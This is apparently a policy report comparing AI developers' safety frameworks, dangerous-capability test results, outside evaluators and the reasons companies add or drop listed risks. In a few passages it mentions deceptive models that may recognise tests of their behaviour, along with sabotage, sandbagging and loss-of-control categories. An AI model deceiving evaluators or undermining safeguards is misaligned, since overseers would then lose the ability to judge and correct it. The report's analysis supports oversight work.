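xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 15 points higher than Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 on the virology test, yet Meta rates Muse Spark 1.1 high risk before safeguards, while xAI places Grok 4.6 below its thresholds. The cyber results are similar. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 59 per cent on CyberGym, and Meta could not rule out high risk. Grok 4.6 scored nearly 80 per cent, and xAI stressed its value to defenders.

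The companies used different test set-ups, so the gaps may be smaller than they look. Meta also relied on many other tests, and xAI may have a defensible threshold that it hasn't published. But readers can follow how Meta got from its test results to its rating and disagree with its reasoning, which they can't do for xAI.

### Benchmarks that no longer tell models apart

Some tests have become too easy to inform a decision. Meta compared five models from four developers on WMDP-Bio, and all scored between 86.8 and 90.4 per cent, well above the roughly 60 per cent that one group of experts scored on part of the test. Scores this close together can't show whether one model is more dangerous than another, or than its own predecessor.

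Cybench has the same weakness. Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.5 are 7 points apart on it, which suggests similar ability, but GPT-5.5 completed about eighteen times as many tasks on ExploitGym. GPT-5.5 completed 129 of the 869 tasks with two hours for each, and Muse Spark 1.1 completed 7 with four hours for each.

An easy test is still useful as a first filter, because a model that fails it probably can't do anything harder. Meta uses Cybench this way, treating a high score as a reason to run more realistic tests and not as a finding in itself. Refusal tests also become less informative over time. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI noted that its recent models already scored close to perfect on its standard set of disallowed requests, and it reported other tests as well.

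### Two outside assessments

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' written promises. The median score was 16 per cent for identifying risks and 17 per cent for analysing and evaluating them. A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would have scored 47 and 39 per cent respectively.

Most of the twelve scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had identified. Comparing a framework's list with a model's report can't reveal that weakness, because the comparison covers only the risks on the list. All twelve also scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, which helps explain why a claim such as xAI's is hard to test.

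The risk assessment grade in the Future of Life Institute's index covers the testing companies had carried out, including dangerous-capability tests, uplift trials and outside testing before release.

| Developer | Risk assessment grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | C+ |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | D− |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

OpenAI got the highest grade of the three, a C+, because it ran a broader set of tests and used more varied outside testers. The index has no grades for Amazon or Microsoft.

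The two assessments rank the second-tier developers differently. Meta and G42 scored above Google DeepMind in the assessment of written promises, but in the index, no second-tier developer matched any of the leading three for testing. Part of the difference may come from timing, since the index is more recent. Its evidence collection ended on 3 June 2026, before Meta published its report on Muse Spark 1.1, so Meta's grade may understate its current practice.

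### Tests of risks that a framework doesn't list

The index criticised xAI for having no data on automated AI research. xAI has since published some, though not as safety evidence. The "R&D enablement" section of the Grok 4.6 card covers how well the model can help train and evaluate new versions of itself. Grok 4.6 scored 61.1 per cent on an internal test of model-development work, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 52.6 per cent.

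xAI also asked an earlier version of the model to make its own chat service faster. In five hours it tried 297 changes and proposed seven. Three are now in use, and together they speed up the two main stages of producing an answer by 1.5 and 3.1 per cent. Gains of that size are far from the doubled pace of progress in Anthropic's threshold, but they come from a model improving the system that runs it.

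Anthropic, OpenAI and Google treat the ability to automate AI research as a risk, while xAI presents it as a selling point and says it expects progress here to improve the model's other skills. xAI's framework doesn't cover this risk, so no score on these tests would require xAI to act, and its grade for automated AI research stays at 0. The results are still worth recording because they show that xAI can measure the ability and has chosen not to set a threshold for it.

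Meta handles unlisted risks more clearly. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes tests of content safety and general behaviour, and states that these fall outside the framework's catastrophic domains. Readers can use the results while knowing that Meta hasn't committed to these tests and may drop them from its next report.

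## Judging whether a developer can assess the risks it lists

A model's report may lack a result because the developer skipped the test or had nobody who could run it. Testing for each risk requires different specialists and a different kind of access, and some of these are much easier to obtain than others.

### What each assessment needs

| Risk | People | Equipment or access | Can money supply it? |
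|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Biologists and people who can run trials | A laboratory, volunteers and ethics approval | Yes, given about a year |
| Nuclear weapons | Weapons specialists with security clearance | Classified information | No, a government must grant access |
| Cyberattacks | Experts in breaking into systems | Realistic networks, cut off from the internet | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Researchers who use the model every day | Records of how fast the company's own research moves | Only partly, because the company must do such research |
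| Deceptive alignment | Alignment and interpretability researchers | The model's weights and internal activity | Only partly, because the methods are immature |

The best-documented example is in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. The volunteers worked without guidance on basic laboratory tasks for eight weeks. Each was scheduled for 39 four-hour sessions, for a total of almost 24,000 hours.

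Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. So few succeeded that the results are consistent with AI having multiplied the success rate by 2.6 or having cut it by three-quarters. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested a modest benefit. The trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are far stronger.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to one of its researchers in a post published by METR (2026). The researcher says finding skilled people, especially those who can organise such a study, is a bigger barrier than cost. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, so the researcher proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker tests at each release in between. Even the leading developers don't run a trial for every model. None of the nine companies in the Future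 of Life Institute's summer index reported one for the flagship model that the institute assessed, although Anthropic had run trials for its previous model.

Studies that need no laboratory are cheaper, but they can't measure hands-on laboratory skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, tested 57 novices on written and computer-based tasks. Lack of hands-on skill is often the main obstacle for an untrained person, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory.

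Developers lack the secret knowledge needed to assess nuclear weapons risks. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, which tested Claude models in a secure environment for a year and then gave the company a list of warning signs that could be shared outside classified settings. Anthropic used the list to build a filter, which caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries in a test with invented prompts and raised no false alarms. The filter detects dangerous conversations, but only the agency's experts can judge how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

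Cyber tests need targets that resemble real organisations, because the best models now solve nearly all the simpler practice contests. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 15 emulated networks, and the UK AI Security Institute ran a simulated attack on a corporate network for Anthropic. A developer also needs staff who can keep these test networks isolated. Anthropic's break-ins began with a supplier's misconfigured test environment, so a developer that buys its test networks still has to be able to check them.

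A deceptive model may recognise tests of its behaviour, so interpretability researchers study its internal activity instead. They need the model's weights to do this. A company that trains its own models has the weights but may not have researchers who can do this work.

### Google's note on its own research

In its framework, Google explains why it assesses automated AI research differently from other risks. For most risks, it assumes that outsiders may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities, so its tests have to be conservative. But it doesn't expect any other group to put "significantly more effort" into machine learning research than it does. It may therefore treat its own progress in speeding up that research, alongside formal tests, as evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold.

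The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Google has thousands of researchers, vast computing power and a strong incentive to use its models well. If the models have barely sped up Google's work, they probably wouldn't transform anyone else's. But the note rules out only *significantly* more effort, and a rival could make better use of the same effort. Google's progress also shows only what its staff have achieved with a model so far, and they may need months to learn how to use a new one.

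Anthropic and OpenAI rely on inside information too. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.7 had not reached its research threshold based on the pace of improvement across its models and a senior official's judgement, which was informed by talking to employees and watching how they worked. Anthropic also ran task-based tests but did not base the decision on them. One of OpenAI's tests uses 20 real problems that each delayed its research by at least a day, and a company that does no frontier research has no such problems to draw on.

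A developer without a comparable research programme can't use Google's argument. If a company with 20 researchers finds that its model hasn't sped up their work, the model may be weak, or the company may have too little computing power to run the experiments the model suggests. A large laboratory that obtained the same model might speed up its research far more. The smaller company therefore has to assume, as Google does for weapons, that others will try harder, and it has to rely on conservative tests. It could start with RE-Bench, a public set of seven research tasks that would each take a person several hours. Google uses it as an early indicator for both of its research thresholds.

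The smaller company's own use of the model is less dangerous than a larger company's would be, because it couldn't quickly turn faster research into much more powerful systems. The risk comes mainly from what others might do with the model, so it is greatest if the company publishes the weights.

### What is known about safety staff

Developers disclose little about how many people work on safety. The Future of Life Institute asked nine developers for the number of technical staff on each safety team. Five returned the survey, but only Z.ai gave a figure.

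| Developer | Safety teams named | Staff | Safety publications, 2023 to May 2026 | Deceptive alignment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards and others | Not given | 46 | At least 3 |
| Google DeepMind | No answer to this question | Not given | 40 | 4 |
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight sub-teams and projects | Not given | 28 | 2 |
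| Meta | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment; AI security | Not given | 9 | 4 |
| xAI | Did not return the survey | Not given | 0 | 2 |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | More than 10 | 0 | No framework |

Z.ai's team works on product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, so even the one available number is weak evidence of whether the company could assess deception.

The counts of publications relevant to extreme risks are a rough guide to expertise, since a company may keep good work private, but the gap between 46 papers and none is large enough to take into account. xAI did not return the survey this time, though it had for every edition since the first. The index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and advised the company to build one.

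Meta's framework makes a Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for risk assessments, and commits the Chief AI Officer to providing enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" work. Meta doesn't say how much that is. The range of tests in its July report on Muse Spark 1.1 is better evidence than this commitment that the resources exist.

### Who can fill the gaps

#### Outside evaluators

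A developer that lacks specialists can hire them. The summer index lists who tested each company's flagship model before release.

| Developer and model | Outside evaluators | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | Biology, cyber, deception |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | CBRN, cyber, loss of control, manipulation |
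| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Deloitte and four others | Biology, cyber, loss of control, refusals |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK government institute | Cyber, alignment |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None named | None |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | None |

Apollo Research appears three times, and SecureBio and Irregular twice each. There are so few specialist organisations that a small developer may have to wait behind much larger customers. Even OpenAI can't always get the evaluator it wants. METR chose not to test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity and partly because it was already working on a longer assessment of OpenAI's research and loss-of-control risks.

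Evaluators also get limited time and access. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the longest continuous access before release lasted two to three weeks, far too short for a laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran. OpenAI and Meta gave evaluators versions without refusal training, and Google DeepMind switched off its filters. None of the three reported letting evaluators examine a model's internal activity, although the survey listed this as an option. Outside testing can therefore make up for a lack of in-house skill better in biology and cyber than in deception.

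The evaluators usually depend on the developer for money as well. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators and says that payment never depends on the results, but it makes the final decision on what appears in its system cards.

The EU Code requires signatories to use independent evaluators unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception is fair to small companies, but it means a shortage of evaluators can leave a model without outside testing.

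#### Government institutes

Governments can run tests that no contractor can. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, including in classified settings. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. xAI names all four CBRN risks but reported only a refusal test for nuclear and radiological weapons, so government testing could help it learn what its models are capable of in those two areas.

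The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has since become a less dependable substitute. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). Outsiders also cannot easily find out what the testing should involve, because the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

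Political disputes can also threaten a developer's access to government help. By early March, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology. Salem (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the order could affect the company's nuclear work. A developer that depends on one agency for its nuclear assessment needs a plan for losing that agency's help.

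#### Shared tests

The Frontier Model Forum lets developers share some of the cost. Its AI Safety Fund supported a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and the Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions are available to safety teams, regulators and academics. The Forum also helped pay for the laboratory trial, according to its *Latest from the FMF*. The trial covered models from three developers at once, and most of its cost is fixed, so adding another company's model would be fairly cheap.

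Governments and contractors are also building shared tests. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it built with the US centre to help agencies judge a model's risk (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

Someone still has to interpret the score from a shared test. Meta and xAI both used the virology test and reached opposite conclusions about risk. Such tests also become outdated quickly, and models already beat experts on most biology benchmarks. METR's post estimates that the virology test cost $0.4 million and another biology benchmark $2.9 million, so developing replacements isn't necessarily cheaper than running a trial.

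#### The maker of a licensed model

A company that builds on another developer's model can reasonably start from that developer's test results if it uses the model as supplied, with the original safeguards. The results become less useful once the company trains the model further, removes a filter or gives the model new tools. A model that was harmless as a chatbot may be able to attack a network once it can run commands. The original developer didn't test the model with the new training or tools, so the company using it has to.

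### Does capacity limit coverage?

A lack of staff does not explain the gaps in frameworks. Magic is small, but it listed automated AI research, a difficult risk that xAI and NVIDIA leave out despite having far more money. Magic's size may, however, explain why it put off writing the tests.

At large companies too, expertise makes a good assessment possible but doesn't determine what the company promises. Meta has published far less safety research than Anthropic or OpenAI, yet its commitment on deceptive alignment is more complete than either of theirs. Anthropic had a year of government help testing its models for nuclear risks, but its voluntary policy still has no nuclear threshold.

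Microsoft and Amazon can afford any assessment on the market, so how they staff this work is their choice. Amazon has already run uplift studies with its Nova Premier model, so it knows how to commission specialists. Microsoft extended its framework to loss of control in February 2026.

The specialists are scarce, as METR's post confirms, and that is a fair excuse for a few months' delay. But both companies promised in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and the biology trial took its team of four little more than a year. A company that began hiring when it made that promise would have had time to build a team for most of these risks.

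A reader can judge whether a developer was unable or unwilling to assess a risk by asking whether a reasonable budget would have produced the assessment before release. SB 53 requires a framework at $500 million in annual revenue, and the $1.9 million trial would cost a company of that size less than 0.4 per cent of a year's revenue. If such a company skips biology trials, it has chosen not to pay for them. But it can't buy classified nuclear knowledge at any price, so it may be unable to assess nuclear risks alone.

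Not paying for a trial can be sensible if a developer's model is far less capable than others that have already been through one, because the trial would add little. The developer should give that reason and name the models it is comparing against, so that others can dispute the comparison.

### A checklist for a smaller developer

A hypothetical company has 200 staff and $60 million in revenue. It trains an open-weights model further on code and sells it as an agent that can run commands. It has 20 researchers and a safety team of three security engineers, a machine learning researcher and a policy manager. Its draft framework lists biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and deceptive alignment.

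The company or its regulator can work through these questions.

| Question | The company's answer | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Who on the staff could spot a misleading result? | The engineers for cyber, nobody for biology | Hire an outside biologist to interpret the scores |
| What access is missing, and is it for sale? | Classified nuclear knowledge, which is not | Apply to a government institute and call the risk exploratory |
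| What has changed since the original developer tested the model? | New training and the ability to run commands | Repeat the cyber, research and deception tests, and check that biology scores haven't risen |
| Has an outside evaluator agreed to a date and to adequate access? | Yes for cyber; the deception specialist is busy for four months | Give the specialist the weights, and limit the release until the test is done |
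| Could the company withdraw the model? | Yes, while it runs only on the company's servers | Keep the weights private until the tests are complete |
| What happens if a test is late or inconclusive? | The draft doesn't say | Apply the safeguards for a model that has reached the threshold |

The last answer is the most serious fault in the draft and the easiest to correct. Without a default for tests it can't carry out, the company can treat each one as a reason to go ahead.

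The company should not run its own biology trial, which would cost more than 3 per cent of its revenue and could take longer than the model stays in use. If ten developers shared the cost equally, each would pay $190,000. Until a shared trial has results, the company can use the virology test and add filters if its model scores as well as experts do. METR's post accepts such an interim arrangement only where a developer can still tighten its safeguards after release, which is another reason to keep the weights private.

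For automated research, the company could run RE-Bench and set a score above which it would restrict access for customers that train frontier models. It could also ask its largest customers whether the agent has sped up their AI work. It should not cite its own researchers' unchanged pace as proof of safety.

A regulator could then accept a full commitment on cyberattacks, where the company has both staff and an evaluator. It could accept one on biological weapons once the company has signed up the biologist, and one on automated research once the company has set the score. Nuclear weapons and deceptive alignment should stay exploratory, with a named institute or specialist and a date for each. If those dates pass without a test, the regulator should request the company's applications and correspondence to see whether it was turned away or never asked.

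## Testing the explanations for gaps

A large developer can afford most assessments, so a gap in the risks its framework covers needs an explanation besides cost. There are at least seven possible explanations, and each implies different things about what the frameworks contain and when they change.

| Possible cause | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Measurability | Developers list the same testable risks and add others soon after good tests appear |
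| Legal duty | New entries match the legal lists, appear near the laws' deadlines and are in the documents the laws require |
| Research capacity | Developers with more specialists list more risks |
| Business model | Companies with similar customers have similar lists |
| Distance from the frontier | Leaders list the most advanced risks, and others add them as they catch up |
| Leaders' beliefs | Lists differ most on disputed risks and change when leaders change their minds |
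| Reluctance to make binding promises | Companies name risks without thresholds, or loosen the response as their models get close |

### The entries added in 2026

Legal duty explains these additions best, and the strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's two frameworks. Both are in force, but only the newer one lists manipulation. The same staff, customers and leaders are behind both, so they can't explain the difference. OpenAI describes the newer framework as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of frontier AI laws. According to OpenAI's announcement, the older one includes practices that go beyond those requirements.

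xAI credits the EU Code in footnotes to its four domains. Microsoft's February 2026 revision has headings for loss of control and manipulation, the two risks in the Code that METR had not recorded for Microsoft in December.

The evidence for Meta is less direct. Meta's change log records the addition of loss of control but cites no law. In the same revision, however, Meta began to count a model as "frontier" if its training, including fine-tuning, used at least 10²⁶ operations, which matches the definition in SB 53. Meta probably had the law in mind, but adopting its definition doesn't prove that Meta also adopted its list of risks.

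Older entries that match the law are much weaker evidence, because lawmakers also learned from companies. Williams and Freund note that company frameworks were a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### Why Microsoft and Amazon listed AI research

The law can't explain why Microsoft and Amazon covered automated AI research in 2025, because neither SB 53 nor the EU Code lists that risk as a separate domain.

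Distance from the frontier doesn't explain the gaps either. Magic, a small start-up, listed automated AI research, while xAI did not, even though its models compete with the leaders'. Meta writes that its listed outcomes "need not reflect current capabilities" of its models. Distance from the frontier matches the scores from Stelling and colleagues only at the extremes, where Anthropic came first and Cohere last, with 8 per cent. Magic is also a counterexample to the explanation based on research capacity.

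How easily a risk can be measured helps explain why nearly every developer lists biological weapons and few list manipulation. It explains differences between companies less well, since they can all read the same research and buy many of the same tests. xAI publishes scores for how well its model improves AI systems, but doesn't list this as a risk.

Imitation, which is missing from the table, is a more likely explanation. In METR's December 2025 survey, Amazon covers the same three domains as Anthropic, and Microsoft covers almost the same ones. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If so, a company's list of risks may mostly reflect what was in the leaders' documents when it wrote its own, and little of its own analysis.

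### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI said it removed persuasion in April 2025 because many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and because persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm.

Others gave Goldman and Kahn different explanations. Oren Etzioni, former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned of a troubling trend if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models came close to posing them. A safety researcher who asked not to be named defended the decision, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release.

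The researcher's point does not explain why OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. OpenAI could have moved it to the new Research Categories, as it did with other risks that were hard to measure. The post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticizes OpenAI for not doing even this.

Bogen's concern fits the timing. OpenAI had rated recent models "medium" for persuasion and, under its old rules, would not release a model that posed more than medium risk. But the revision relaxed that rule for every category, so OpenAI did not have to drop persuasion to release a more persuasive model. Dropping it did spare the company from testing models for persuasion and from adding any safeguards that a high result would have required.

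Etzioni's suggestion is harder to check. OpenAI kept its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, so it was not openly pursuing that business, but it may still have wanted faster releases.

OpenAI's point about severity is more consistent than it first appears, because the newer framework's example of severe harm is far smaller than the older one's definition. Manipulation could therefore meet the newer standard but not the older one. The standards themselves are weak, however, because a stolen election may kill nobody and the harm it does has no obvious monetary value.

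EU law may have influenced OpenAI's decisions to drop persuasion and later to restore it. When OpenAI dropped it in 2025, some Members of the European Parliament were complaining that the draft EU Code had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final Code made manipulation one of its four required risks, and OpenAI listed it again ten months later. OpenAI did not cite the draft as a reason for dropping persuasion, so the timing may be a coincidence.

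### Why Anthropic has no cyber row

Measurability, capacity and distance from the frontier don't explain why Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Good tests of cyber capabilities exist, the company runs them, and its models are among the most capable.

Anthropic writes that it wants to keep its policy "focused" and to meet other legal requirements separately. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now consider the removed risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That is plausible for radiological weapons but less plausible for cyberattacks, which Anthropic included in its proposal for federal law four months after rewriting the policy.

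A developer may also leave a risk out of its framework because it is reluctant to make a promise that would be expensive to keep. Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because expensive safeguards or a pause would follow. The same incentive could discourage a company from writing a threshold that its models might already meet.

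But Anthropic could have added a row for cyberattacks without committing itself to much. For misaligned systems, it promises only to report. Its industry-wide recommendations also omit cyberattacks, even though they don't bind Anthropic at all. The omission therefore looks like a decision about scope, though an unexplained one.

### Speculative risks and enterprise customers

Cohere, xAI and Meta all express doubts about the evidence on catastrophic risks, but they reached different decisions:

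- Cohere announced that it was "not focused on speculative risks" and set no thresholds for them. Its framework adds that studies of catastrophic capabilities often lack "clear theoretical threat models".
- xAI calls exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". It lists the risk anyway, without a threshold.
- Meta reports "considerable divergence in expert opinion" about how AI will develop and how soon. It added loss of control with a threshold.

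Doubt alone therefore doesn't determine what a company lists. Inferring leaders' beliefs from a framework and then using those beliefs to explain the framework is also circular, so statements made elsewhere are better evidence. OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026, while the company's thresholds for self-improvement still dated from April 2025. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, and a self-improvement threshold that applies earlier would support the idea that leaders' beliefs affect what the framework contains.

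Cohere's business model seems to explain more about its coverage than its doubts do, because Cohere sets its priorities by what its enterprise customers need. Selling to enterprises may explain why Cohere included the risk of biased hiring tools, but not why it left out the catastrophic risks, since Microsoft and Amazon also sell AI to businesses and both set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.

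Business model explains Meta's list even less well. Meta runs social networks, so it has good reason to worry about both scams and political manipulation, but of the two it lists only scams.

### Wider lists and looser promises

Developers' reluctance to make binding promises explains how strong their commitments are better than it explains which risks they cover. Four framework revisions added risks while loosening a rule.

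| Revision | Risks added | Rule loosened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Sandbagging and undermining safeguards, as Research Categories | Models above medium risk could be released with sufficient safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Sabotage by AI systems | The implied promise to pause if risks became unacceptable was gone |
| Meta, April 2026 | Loss of control | "Stop" at the critical level became "Develop with Mitigations" |
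| xAI, June 2026 | Harmful manipulation | Two numerical limits on release disappeared |

Meta's revision also made one rule stricter. A model used to reach the high level only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, but now it does so if it could "substantially contribute" to one. More models should therefore need safeguards, even though Meta no longer promises to stop.

Companies and critics both give competition as the main reason for looser promises. Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version abandons many previous commitments. OpenAI's 2025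 framework lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI's remain more protective. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure "really governs their decisions".

If reluctance also determined which risks developers list, those with shorter lists should make fewer firm promises. METR's survey offers only slight support for this. Of the six developers that listed automated AI research, five had conditions for halting development, compared with three of the other six. With so few developers, a difference at least this large in the expected direction would occur by chance about 27 per cent of the time.

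### When a gap is justified

Some gaps are reasonable. A company whose models are far behind the leaders' can't use them to speed up AI research much, and a customer who wants to automate research can choose a better model. A threshold for such a company would add paperwork but little safety. Anthropic's policy supports part of this argument. In it, Anthropic asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens and expects the near-term danger of sabotage to arise mostly inside major AI companies.

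But a company can catch up before it revises its framework. Suppose the leaders' models reach a research threshold in January and those of a smaller company, eight months behind, reach it in September. If the smaller company reviews its framework every December and omitted the risk last time, it would have no rule for that risk for three months. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks in seven months, so an eight-month lag offers little protection. Copying can also shorten the lag. xAI warns that training a model on another model's reasoning can quickly reproduce advanced capabilities with far less computing power.

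The argument is also weaker for models with open weights. Such a model may be well behind the frontier and still be the best one available to people whom the leading companies refuse to serve. They can train it further and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. The developer should therefore compare its model with the best alternative those people have, not with the best model in the world.

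Agent products can be dangerous without being advanced. Most of the break-ins during Anthropic's tests needed only basic techniques, so a company that lets a less capable model run commands on real systems could have a similar accident. Meta considers loss of control about equally likely in every type of deployment, including internal use. Being behind the frontier can therefore justify leaving automated AI research out of a framework for a time, but it is a poor reason to leave out the risk of agents causing damage through reckless actions.

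Few developers have made this argument for themselves. NVIDIA comes closest by saying that it is not developing frontier models. Cohere argues that the research is immature, which is a weaker defence because a company at the frontier could say the same. A developer with a good reason to omit a risk should still state what would make it add the risk, such as a model scoring above a set level on a public research test. xAI could not easily make this argument, given Grok 4.6's results on AI development work.

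### What dates can and can't show

Dates can rule out some causes, since a law can't have prompted an entry written before the law existed in any form. But dates can't show which cause was responsible when several arrived together. Between January and August 2026, for example, SB 53 took effect, EU regulators gained the power to impose fines, and models improved rapidly. Companies also prepare for laws in advance, so an entry that appears before a law's deadline may still be a response to that law.

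Developers outside both laws would be a useful comparison. If they also added loss of control and manipulation in 2026, the laws would be a less likely reason that regulated developers did so. G42, Naver and Magic are candidates, but someone would first have to check which rules apply to them and whether their frameworks have changed since METR's December survey.

Internal records would reveal more:

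| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Dated drafts, with comments | Whether a risk entered the list before or after staff discussed the law |
| OpenAI's persuasion tests from early 2025 | Whether its models were close to "high" when it dropped the category |
| The reasoning of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Whether severity, measurability or cost decided the matter |
| Anthropic's reasons for the 2026 rewrite | Whether it judged cyberattacks less severe or chose to handle them elsewhere |

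Companies have promised to record or publish some of their reasoning. OpenAI's framework requires it to document its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, though not to publish them in full. Anthropic's Risk Reports must include its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. Meta promises a justification for each future update, but its April change log mostly lists changes without the reasons for them.

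Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. They found that frameworks often don't explicitly state the reasons for their thresholds, and recommended explicit criteria for deciding which risks are in scope. Developers could go further and publish a dated entry for every severe risk they considered but left out, giving the reason, the evidence and what would make them reconsider.
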